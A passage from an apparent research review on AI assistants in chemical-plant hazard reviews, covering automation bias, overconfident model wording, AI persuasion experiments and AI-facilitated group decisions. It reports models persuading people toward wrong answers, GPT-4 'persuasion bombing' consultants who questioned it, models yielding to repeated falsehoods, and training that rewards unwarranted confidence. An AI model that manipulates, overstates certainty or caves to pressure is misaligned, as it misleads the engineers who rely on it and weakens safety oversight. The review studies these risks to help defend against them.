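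Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that automation made people more careful. In their experiment, 55 students earned a small sum for each pump of an on-screen balloon, but lost the money for that balloon if it burst. The students pumped by hand in some rounds, while in others the computer kept pumping until they told it to stop. Among the balloons that did not burst, the students averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, a medium-sized difference of 0.55 standard deviations. Chen and Zhang attribute the caution to a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens.

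The computer in that experiment carried out the action, whereas an AI assistant in a review only advises. In another experiment, Chen and Zhang gave students a decision aid and varied how often it failed to warn them. Students took more risk when the aid was more reliable. This is closer to a review team's situation, and it suggests that engineers might accept smaller safety margins as their assistant improves. A game played for pennies is weak evidence, but a plant could watch for the same shift toward risk in its own decisions.

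### Remedies for the individual reviewer

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is the remedy that best fits the attention account, because it makes them examine the evidence for themselves. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more if its recommendation appears before they have formed a view. In the studies they cite, people who formed a view before consulting the AI used it more appropriately and decided more accurately. The review gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much a hazard team would gain. Kerin's advice to work through the node before looking at the AI's version follows the same principle.

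The main drawback of analysing every node before opening the draft is that the team loses most of the time the draft would have saved in meetings. The assistant could still save some time by helping with the writing up, which by DOE's estimate tends to take longer than the study itself. A quicker version would be for each engineer to note the worst credible event and its likely causes for a node before reading the assistant's rows. This would also keep the engineers in practice. However, people who have written down their own answers may dismiss a good suggestion because it is not theirs.

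Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring a signature on an AI-drafted worksheet is easy, but on this evidence it may achieve almost nothing.

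Making checks easier looks more promising. The experiment with 2,784 people showed that even a little extra effort discourages corrections, and Skitka's students ignored the computer's authority when the competing evidence was equally easy to see. Each safeguard in a worksheet could link to the place on the drawing where the device appears, so the reviewer would find out in seconds if there is no such device. Someone would have to build these links and update them as the plant changes, and a link to the wrong revision of a drawing could falsely reassure the reviewer.

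Links don't help reviewers notice a missing row. Software could show these omissions by listing every pipe, vessel and valve on the drawing that no row mentions. This only requires comparing two lists, so nobody would have to trust the assistant's judgment. The comparison would still miss a hazard such as corrosion on a pipe that the worksheet mentions for another reason.

Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A plant could delete a known hazard from a draft, add a safeguard that the plant does not have, and check whether the team notices either change. The drill would take some of the team's time, and someone would have to make sure every planted error was removed before the worksheet was used. But the plant would learn its own error rates, which experiments on students in flight simulators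 cannot measure.

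## Experiments on confident wording and persuasive replies

The aid in Skitka's flight simulator gave brief instructions, so her experiments cannot show whether people follow advice more readily when it is well written. An AI assistant's text can make a wrong worksheet row more convincing by reading smoothly, by stating certainty with words such as "definitely", and by arguing for a conclusion with reasons and answers to objections. These call for different remedies, although people often group them together as "persuasive AI". An editor can delete "definitely" in seconds, but a page of reasons takes much longer to deal with.

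### Smooth prose

There is little evidence on the effect of polished wording alone. In their review *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that models can imitate experts through citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and that users may then mistake polish for reliability. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so professional skill did not prevent this error. The lawyers may have been misled by the format of the citations, or they may have been in a hurry.

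To isolate the effect of polished prose, researchers would have to give two groups the same claims, stated with the same certainty, in a polished version for one and a clumsy version for the other. Nobody seems to have done this with a hazard analysis.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. That AI could presumably still write smoothly, so its earlier advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. This is an indirect and weak test of how much fluency matters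 to an engineer comparing an assistant with a less articulate colleague, because debaters are fluent too. Still, the length of an assistant's replies is probably a greater risk to a review team than their fluency.

### Stated certainty

Researchers have tested confident wording more directly, because they can change a few words and leave the rest of an answer alone. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing how certain each answer was. About 15 per cent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49 per cent for the smaller Llama model. Neither Llama model was noticeably more accurate when its wording was strong than when it was weak.

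They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, who took part in both that language and English. Each person saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The last column below is the product of the first two, and estimates how often a strongly worded answer would be wrong and a person would rely on it anyway.

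| Language | People relied on strongly worded answers | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The multiplication assumes that people cannot tell the wrong confident answers from the right ones. That was true in the experiment, where they never saw the answer itself, but an engineer reading a full worksheet row has more information to judge by. The two percentages also come from different sets of questions, so the last column is only a rough guide.

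People relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. This matters for a HAZOP worksheet because most of its cells are bare statements. Deleting "definitely" from a row does not make it neutral, since readers may still take the statement as settled.

Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because polite Japanese contains so many hedges that readers stop treating them as warnings. When a company translates a hazard analysis for a plant abroad, readers there could miss some of the warnings even if every word is translated correctly.

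Hedges can nevertheless improve decisions. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, and most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Engineering reports normally use the impersonal style, so their hedges may help readers less.

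Kim and colleagues followed this in 2025 with an experiment on 308 people that varied the material supporting an AI's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation in a worksheet can therefore make an incorrect row more convincing, unless it gives readers something to check.

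### Why training rewards confident answers

Rathi and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research for why models sound more confident than they should. First, models learn from text such as online forums, where people often word their questions confidently and hedge their answers, so confident wording is a poor sign of a correct answer. Second, in a later stage of training, people compare answers and tend to prefer the more certain ones.

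A small calculation shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare two answers about a relief valve:

- A: "The valve can handle a blocked outlet."
- B: "The valve can probably handle a blocked outlet, but nobody has checked this case."

A rater who cannot inspect the valve may find A more helpful because it settles the question. Developers commonly fit a reward r to such choices, using the formula

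P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely. In the standard theory, it multiplies the odds of A over B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a typical value, the multiplier is about 58. A model that originally wrote A and B equally often would then write A about 98 per cent of the time, although four raters in ten preferred B.

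Real training usually stops short of this theoretical result, and the raters' preference may be weaker than in the example. The same process would favour B if the raters knew that nobody had checked the valve and marked A down for it. The problem therefore comes from asking people to judge answers they cannot verify, and a developer could reduce it by paying engineers to do the rating.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

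In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether advisers could persuade people to choose right or wrong answers on a quiz. The 888 participants answered ten two-option questions, which covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human adviser or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human advisers earned money when they persuaded the participant.

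| Adviser | Quiz score when it argued for the right answer | Quiz score when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2 per cent. Claude raised scores by about 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered them by about 15 when it argued for a falsehood. Both effects were larger than those of the human advisers.

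An adviser with these effects would raise the average score if it argued for the right answer more than about 55 per cent of the time, as most current assistants would on most subjects. But if each mistake it caused did ten times as much harm as each one it prevented, it would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time to do more good than harm. This could happen in a safety review if the assistant's correct arguments mostly spared the team needless stops while its wrong ones led to false clearances.

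Liu and colleagues also examined why Claude was more persuasive than humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". People followed Claude more often than they followed humans, by roughly 8 points, and a statistical analysis linked about 1.5 of those points to these words. The researchers found no such link for hedges. They did not vary the wording, so something else that accompanied the certainty may have persuaded people. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that the words caused the effect.

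Participants became warier of Claude with practice. They followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed humans on the first question, and the gap shrank by about a point with each later question. After resisting one of Claude's wrong arguments, participants followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Human advisers lost almost no influence in the same situation. This is encouraging, but Claude argued for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, which gave people many chances to notice its errors. A team whose assistant is wrong on one row in twenty would learn this wariness much more slowly, and might accept several wrong rows first.

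Another series of experiments also provides evidence against the idea that truth has a natural advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions, and people rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. However, later corrections reversed the effect, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

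In both studies, researchers had told the model to mislead. Nobody would give an assistant that instruction in a safety review. The danger there is that the assistant argues just as persuasively when it is mistaken, for example when it misreads a drawing as showing a relief valve.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A study at the Boston Consulting Group comes closer to this situation, because the model was defending its own recommendation. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the study, in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the replies.

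When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and analysis. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for "the confusion" and then suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

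Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports a sample of 244. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes 244 consultants from the same firm who did what seems to be the same task with the same model. The 72 participants are therefore probably the members of this larger group who tried to check the model's answers.

The study's main finding is about what GPT-4 wrote, and Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their recommendation as a result. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), an article about the group of 244, reports that some people who asked the AI to check its own work accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer, but it doesn't give a number either. The task also resembles the one in the 2023 experiment at the same firm, where consultants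 with GPT-4 were right less often than those without it. If it is the same task, the model clearly did lead people to wrong answers, but most of those errors may have come from its first answer, before anyone challenged it.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. He adds that a model asked to validate its answer is only doing what people do. The objection that there may be no correct answer is weaker if the two tasks are the same, since most people working without AI agreed on one brand. His point about validation is harder to dismiss, because asking "Are you sure about this figure?" invites a justification, and a longer justification is reasonable when the figure is right. A study would have to compare GPT-4's replies after right and wrong first answers to show that it was stubborn rather than just thorough.

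### Newer models that give way

Newer models do not always defend their first answer. When Okumura asked four of them to reconsider their business advice from a causal perspective, they mostly added the missing caution. His request was gentle rather than hostile, and it gave them a particular angle to consider.

AI models may change their answers too easily. The University of Arizona's news release *Study* reports on research in which seven models gave way to misinformed pressure and argument during a conversation. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), an answer that looked reliable in a single exchange could become unstable once the user repeated a false claim. Testing each question only once would not reveal this instability.

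In a safety review, an assistant that yields to pressure could do more harm than one that refuses to change its answer. Suppose an assistant correctly notes that nobody has checked a relief valve for a blocked outlet. A manager who wants to start the plant replies three times that the valve is fine, and the assistant then agrees and rewrites the entry. The record now shows an apparently independent adviser supporting the manager, and the engineer who shared the assistant's doubt no longer has its support. An equally persistent cautious engineer could persuade the assistant to change its answer and cause a needless stop, but production pressure usually comes from the people who want to proceed.

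A plant could test for both faults using rows whose correct answers it knows. Someone would challenge the assistant's wrong rows with a sound objection, such as pointing to a drawing that lacks the valve, and challenge its right rows with only repeated disagreement. A stubborn assistant would seldom change a row in either case, and a pliable one would change most rows in both. A good one would correct the wrong rows and keep the right ones. Each row needs a fresh conversation with several rounds of disagreement, because the Arizona research suggests one round may not be enough.

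### Engineers who can check a calculation

Most participants in these experiments could not easily check what they read. Liu and colleagues banned their quiz takers from searching the web, and the bilingual participants could only guess from an opening phrase. Engineers can check a reply against drawings, data sheets and their own training. If an assistant writes that a relief valve can pass 12 tonnes of gas an hour and that a blocked outlet would send it 10, an engineer can redo the calculation. Confident wording should make little difference once the engineer has the right number.

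However, the calculation only shows whether the valve can pass 10 tonnes. It takes judgment to decide whether a blocked outlet is the worst case and whether a fire outside the vessel is credible at the same time. These questions are harder to look up, and the answers often determine whether the row ends in "no action". The experiments probably apply better to these judgments than to the arithmetic.

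Long replies from an assistant can also overwhelm people who are able to check them. Suppose an engineer objects to a row and the assistant answers with 20 factual claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. At five minutes per claim, a full check would take 100 minutes. If the engineer checks four and finds them correct, the chance that at least one of the other 16 is wrong is still about 56 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes GPT-4 flooding the consultants with data they had not requested. The consultants had the company's data in front of them, so access to the evidence did not protect everyone.

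Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, doubts more broadly that such results carry over to real life. He accepts that AI systems persuade people in experiments, but argues that there is no evidence of them doing so outside experiments, although every political campaign could use them. This is a serious challenge to forecasts about elections but a weaker one to concerns about safety reviews, because a campaign must first get voters to talk to its AI, whereas a review team has already chosen to consult one and reads what it writes. Engineers may also have no settled opinion on a particular valve, while most voters have one on a candidate.

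Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the matter, in which engineers review the same wrong rows worded plainly, confidently or with supporting arguments, with their usual documents available. The wording would most likely have a small effect on how they review figures they can look up quickly and a larger effect on their judgments about what is credible.

### Remedies in wording

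Hedges have the best experimental support. The work of Kim and colleagues suggests that an assistant should put its doubt at the start of the answer and state it directly. But hedges lose their value if they appear everywhere, as the Japanese results indicate, and a model's own choice of wording may say little about its accuracy. The two Llama models were about as accurate whether their wording was strong or weak. It would be safer to tie each hedge to a fact that someone can verify:

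| Wording | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The relief valve will protect the vessel." | Accept it or start from scratch |
| "The relief valve should protect the vessel." | Worry slightly |
| "I found no calculation for the relief valve with the outlet blocked." | Look for the calculation or ask for one |

The third version identifies what is missing, so the team can also use it as an action item. It depends on the assistant having searched the right files. No experiment has compared these three wordings in a worksheet.

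A neutral style is easy to request, but the evidence for it is weaker. Walsh reports that the researchers in the consultant study advise users to ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives, but the study did not test this advice. Okumura's academic prompt produced more cautious answers, but perhaps only because it asked about causes. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that banning words like "completely" would reduce a model's influence only slightly, if at all, and a bare statement can be just as convincing.

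Limiting the length of replies may work better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI lost its advantage over coached experts when it had to write at human speed and length. A team could ask for the most important reason and where to verify it, then ask for more only after someone has checked it. The limit should not apply to unresolved doubts, since a model told to be brief might leave those out first.

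Another option is to instruct the model to give only accurate information. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, this made models much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but the prompts there had allowed the models to lie. The instruction probably does much less about claims that a model gets wrong by accident, which are the usual problem in a hazard analysis.

The consultant study also recommends checking facts outside the chat. Continuing to question the same assistant gives it more opportunities to argue, which checking a drawing or data sheet avoids. Candelon and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that consultants who used GPT-4 only for selected subtasks and kept control of the analysis reached the right answer more often than those who conversed with it throughout. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so the more careful or capable ones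 may have preferred to use GPT-4 less.

The researchers also suggest that organisations run a second AI system to criticise the first one's output. This could find errors with little effort, but a similar model may misread the same drawing in the same way, and its agreement would then add false reassurance. A colleague who starts with the assistant's explanation can make the same mistake, so Kerin's advice to look at the AI's version last also applies to anyone checking a disputed row.

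## Experiments on group decisions, with and without AI

Most experiments on persuasive wording tested people one at a time, but a safety review is a group discussion. Discussion could correct an assistant's error if one engineer knows something that contradicts it, or spread the error if one engineer accepts it and convinces the rest. Psychologists began studying group decisions decades before language models existed, and more recent experiments have added an AI to the group.

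### Groups without AI

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked management students to advise people who had to choose between a safe option and a risky one. In one case, an electrical engineer could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. The students gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk, first alone and then as a group. In most cases the groups accepted worse odds than their members had on average. Researchers called this the "risky shift", although in a few cases the groups became more cautious. Later experiments found that discussion usually moves a group further in the direction its members already lean, an effect known as group polarisation.

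Group polarisation may occur because members who lean the same way each know slightly different reasons for their view. Discussion exposes everyone to all of those reasons and few from the other side. Polarisation can therefore help or harm safety. Discussion should make a team more cautious if it starts from "not yet shown safe" and less cautious if it badly wants to start the plant. An assistant adds reasons to the discussion, so a chair who asks it to justify the option the team already favours would probably strengthen that preference.

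Groups also overlook what only one member knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had four-person groups choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, more than 80 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups each member received only some of the facts, arranged so that the best candidate looked unimpressive to most of them. Together, these groups still had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate. Researchers call this kind of task a hidden profile.

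Part of the reason is simple probability. If n members know a fact, and each has an independent chance p of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of six engineers has an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all six know comes up 88 per cent of the time, and one that only the corrosion specialist knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. People are also more likely to share facts that support the option they already prefer, according to research that Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) review in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. Davis-Besse resembled a hidden profile, because different people knew about the rust, the clogged filters and the bulletins on boric acid.

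In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had people answer questions alone, state how confident they were, and then decide in groups. The more confident members had more influence on the group's answer. This helps a group only if confident speakers are more often right, and Rathi and colleagues found almost no link between confidence and accuracy in two of the three language models they tested. An assistant could therefore influence a group as much as a confident expert does without being accurate enough to justify it.

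A group can try to protect itself by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared these role-players with members who really disagreed. Real dissent led the others to produce more original ideas, while role-played dissent tended to make people think of more reasons for their existing view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that playing the part can threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group. A review leader would therefore do better to find an engineer who has a doubt, if there is one, than to appoint a devil's advocate.

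### How well groupthink has stood up

The psychologist Irving Janis made the term "groupthink" famous in 1972. He argued that close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve harmony, and his examples included the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He relied on case studies of fiascos, so his evidence has the same selection problem as accident reports.

Laboratory tests have given little support to Janis's claim that closeness among members is the main cause of groupthink. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, whether group members already knew one another made no clear difference, but groups proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts when their leader pressed a view from the start. Robert Baron argued in a 2005 review that the symptoms Janis described, such as self-censorship and an illusion of agreement, are common in ordinary groups, even without the special conditions in Janis's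 theory.

This is worrying for safety reviews, because a team of near-strangers could suppress doubts as readily as a close one. It also suggests that a chair who opens the meeting by reading out the assistant's conclusion might narrow the discussion as Flowers's directive leaders did, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

The most encouraging experiment with AI comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They recruited 414 people online and formed 138 groups of three, who chatted by text and then voted on which of three candidates to hire as a professor. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or funding, rated average, good or exceptional. The right choice was the candidate with the most exceptional ratings, and the participants knew this rule. Everyone could see four of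 the attributes, and each member privately held two more:

| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Known only to member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known only to member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore began with evidence for a different candidate. They could establish that A was the best only by pooling what they knew.

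A third of the groups had no AI help. In another third, each member had a private AI facilitator. In the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. Each time someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or a case for a rival candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the highest score passed 70 out of 100, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. It could see only the candidate ratings that members mentioned in the chat.

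Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) voted unanimously for the right candidate. With either kind of AI facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) did. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 5.64), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The two versions seem to have worked differently. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, an increase that could easily be chance, but they spent less of their discussion repeating facts everyone already had. Participants preferred the shared version. One wrote, a little worryingly, that it "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did".

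The facilitator also had help that would not be available in a safety review. In the shared version, its instructions listed which member held information on which attributes, so it could ask the right person about funding. Nobody can tell a HAZOP assistant who holds the missing fact, although a list of the engineers' specialisms would be a rough substitute. The facilitator's instructions also included a sample summary that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which is how the right answer is identified. A hazard team has no equivalent count for deciding whether a line is safe.

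### Agreement as a warning sign

The AI also made groups more agreeable. Messages of agreement with a candidate rose by 57 per cent with private facilitators and 59 per cent with the shared one, allowing for how much the groups talked. Unanimous votes became more common too. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply these counts:

| Vote | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
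| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

In every condition, about two-thirds of the unanimous groups were right, so unanimity was about as trustworthy with the AI as without it. But unanimity was much more common with the AI, and the share of all groups that agreed on a wrong candidate rose from 17 to 25 per cent. That rise could easily be due to chance. The fall in split votes is unlikely to be due to chance.

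In a safety review, a split vote is useful information. If three engineers think a line can start up and three do not, the conservative response is to pause and find out why they disagree. Suppose a team acts only on unanimous decisions and pauses whenever it is split. Averaged over the two AI conditions, the facilitator would prevent 14.5 pauses per 46 decisions and add 3.5 wrong decisions. If those wrong decisions were all false clearances, this would be worthwhile only if a false clearance did less than about four times as much harm as a pause. Few plants would accept that ratio. However, the 3.5 figure is very uncertain, and the true increase could be zero.

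The experiment's rules also encouraged agreement. Members earned a bonus only if all three voted for the right candidate, so a member who still had doubts gained nothing by voting against the other two. This rule applied to every group, so it cannot explain the AI's effect, but it makes the participants unlike an engineer who can refuse to sign.

Some groups agreed without good grounds. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group could tell, from their own facts and everything in the chat, that A was the best. At least two members could tell in 18 of the groups without AI, 13 of those with private facilitators and 23 of those with the shared one. The groups with private facilitators were right more often even though their members were, if anything, less well informed. In 15 of their 26 successes, at most one member could have justified the choice. Those groups may have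 sensibly deferred to someone who knew more, or they may have been lucky. Neither would satisfy the nuclear principle that a team should establish that an action is safe. The shared facilitator seems better suited to a safety review because it did more to spread the evidence.

The large rise in agreement is surprising because the facilitator was instructed to treat quick agreement as a reason to object. About three-quarters of the participants with a shared facilitator, and over half of those with a private one, saw at least one such objection. Answering an objection may have helped members reach a better-founded view, or it may just have made them feel that they had tested their choice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nearly everyone also received summaries.

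A review team could have each engineer write down a view before the discussion starts, so that the information in a split vote isn't lost. If three engineers had doubts at first and nobody has any at the end, the leader can ask which fact resolved them. If nobody can name one, the team should treat the question as open.

### More sharing without better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues had tested a simpler facilitator on a larger scale and found no improvement in decisions. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message that encouraged them to share information, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. The model posted every 90 seconds, kept a tally of pros and cons, and called on quiet members by name.

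| | No facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city | 60% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 23% |

The groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts, but they did not choose better. The share that chose the best city fell from 31 to 23 per cent, which could be chance. The facts that groups mentioned favoured the best city about twice as often as the groups chose it, so their main problem was how they used information. Facts about the city that everyone initially preferred were more closely linked to the decision than facts about the best city. The management researcher Alan Dennis reported a similar result in 1996.

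Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy here. In 254 of the 281 groups, every member reported the same decision, but only about 74 groups chose the best city. So at least 180 groups, or seven in ten of those that agreed, agreed on a wrong city.

Several differences could explain why one facilitator improved decisions and the other did not. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, let it choose when to intervene, and had it argue for rival candidates. Their participants also knew an exact rule for picking the winner. But the most important difference for a safety review may be which options the members' facts favoured at the start. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, and one member already had evidence for the right one, whereas in the city task all five members' facts favoured the same wrong city.

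Engineers who have all read the same AI draft are more like the groups in the city task. If they read in the draft that corrosion is not a concern, they may all arrive with the same wrong view, and a facilitator that encourages them to talk might not correct it. Engineers who first study different parts of the plant on their own are more like the groups in the hiring task, where facilitation worked. This is another reason to withhold the draft until later, though no hazard analysis experiment has varied when engineers see it.

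### Groups that receive an AI's verdict

In both of those experiments, the AI guided the discussion without recommending an option. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who received an AI's recommendation when predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, including when it was wrong. As with the two-person crews in the flight simulator, extra people did not provide the independent check one might hope for.

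*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some group members may treat the AI's answer as a starting point for their own estimate, while others go along with the group to avoid conflict. These effects could combine. For example, if the assistant's answer persuades two of six engineers and two more go along because they dislike arguing, four people support it although only two found it convincing. The remaining two then face a majority that looks like independent agreement.

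The same researchers tested whether an AI devil's advocate could reduce this reliance. They formed 120 groups of three, some of which later lost a member, and gave them the same kind of prediction task. They deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the training data for the AI that made the recommendations, and it was right on only 48 per cent of such cases, compared with 66 per cent overall. GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four ways. It challenged either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view, and either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

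Accuracy improved only with the version that challenged the AI's recommendation and replied to members as they talked. The improvement was small, at about 0.14 on a standardised scale, and only just statistically significant. It came mainly from cases like those in the AI's training data, not from the unfamiliar cases on which the AI was worst. That is disappointing for hazard analysis, because teams most need a challenge when a hazard is unusual.

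Participants who used this version gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, although their decisions were the most accurate. People whose reasoning has just been questioned may feel less sure of it, perhaps rightly. A plant that chooses an assistant by asking its engineers how well the meeting went could therefore reject the most useful design.

### An AI that argues with the majority

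Engineering reviews have a hierarchy, but most of these experiments don't. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created a mild hierarchy in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor. Their instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer the proven, low-risk option and the junior to prefer a bold one.

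Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with GPT-4o. In half the groups, GPT-4o raised counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior member could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own so that the junior member could disagree safely.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI that also relayed the junior's views |
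|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors but left decisions largely unchanged. Groups followed the seniors about 80 per cent of the time. Relaying juniors' opinions through the AI backfired, because juniors watched the seniors dismiss those opinions as a machine's. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. An engineer who is afraid to contradict the plant manager might gain nothing by having an assistant raise the concern anonymously. The chair may do better to ask each member directly, starting with the most junior.

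In these experiments, the seniors held the cautious view, so an AI devil's advocate that opposed the majority was arguing against caution. If it had been more persuasive, the groups would have taken more risk. A review team that follows the nuclear principle should instead have the assistant challenge every proposal to proceed, whether or not most members support it. If five of six engineers want to delay a start-up, the assistant need not argue for starting. It should still challenge a delay that creates its own danger, such as one that stops a cooling pump.

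Nemeth's results suggest a limit to any artificial dissent. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) argue that language models make poor challengers during a discussion because they have no beliefs or stake in the outcome. They propose that people form their own views first, then use a model to express those views clearly and test them before the meeting. Forming views first fits the evidence on automation bias. Using the model to express them is riskier, because the paper suggests that it mildly affirm each person's reasoning to strengthen their commitment. In a safety review, this would also strengthen commitment to a weak case for running the plant.

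An assistant's challenge does not have to be authentic if it cites real evidence. For example, "The drawing shows no relief valve on this line" is worth checking no matter who raises it. An invented argument for a rival option depends more on the credibility of its source.

### An AI that joins the majority

An assistant can also add to the pressure on a dissenter by agreeing with most of the team. de Jong and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which people conformed to a smaller majority if it included a language model. In a six-person review, a lone engineer who objects to a start-up might therefore give way sooner if the assistant agrees with the others.

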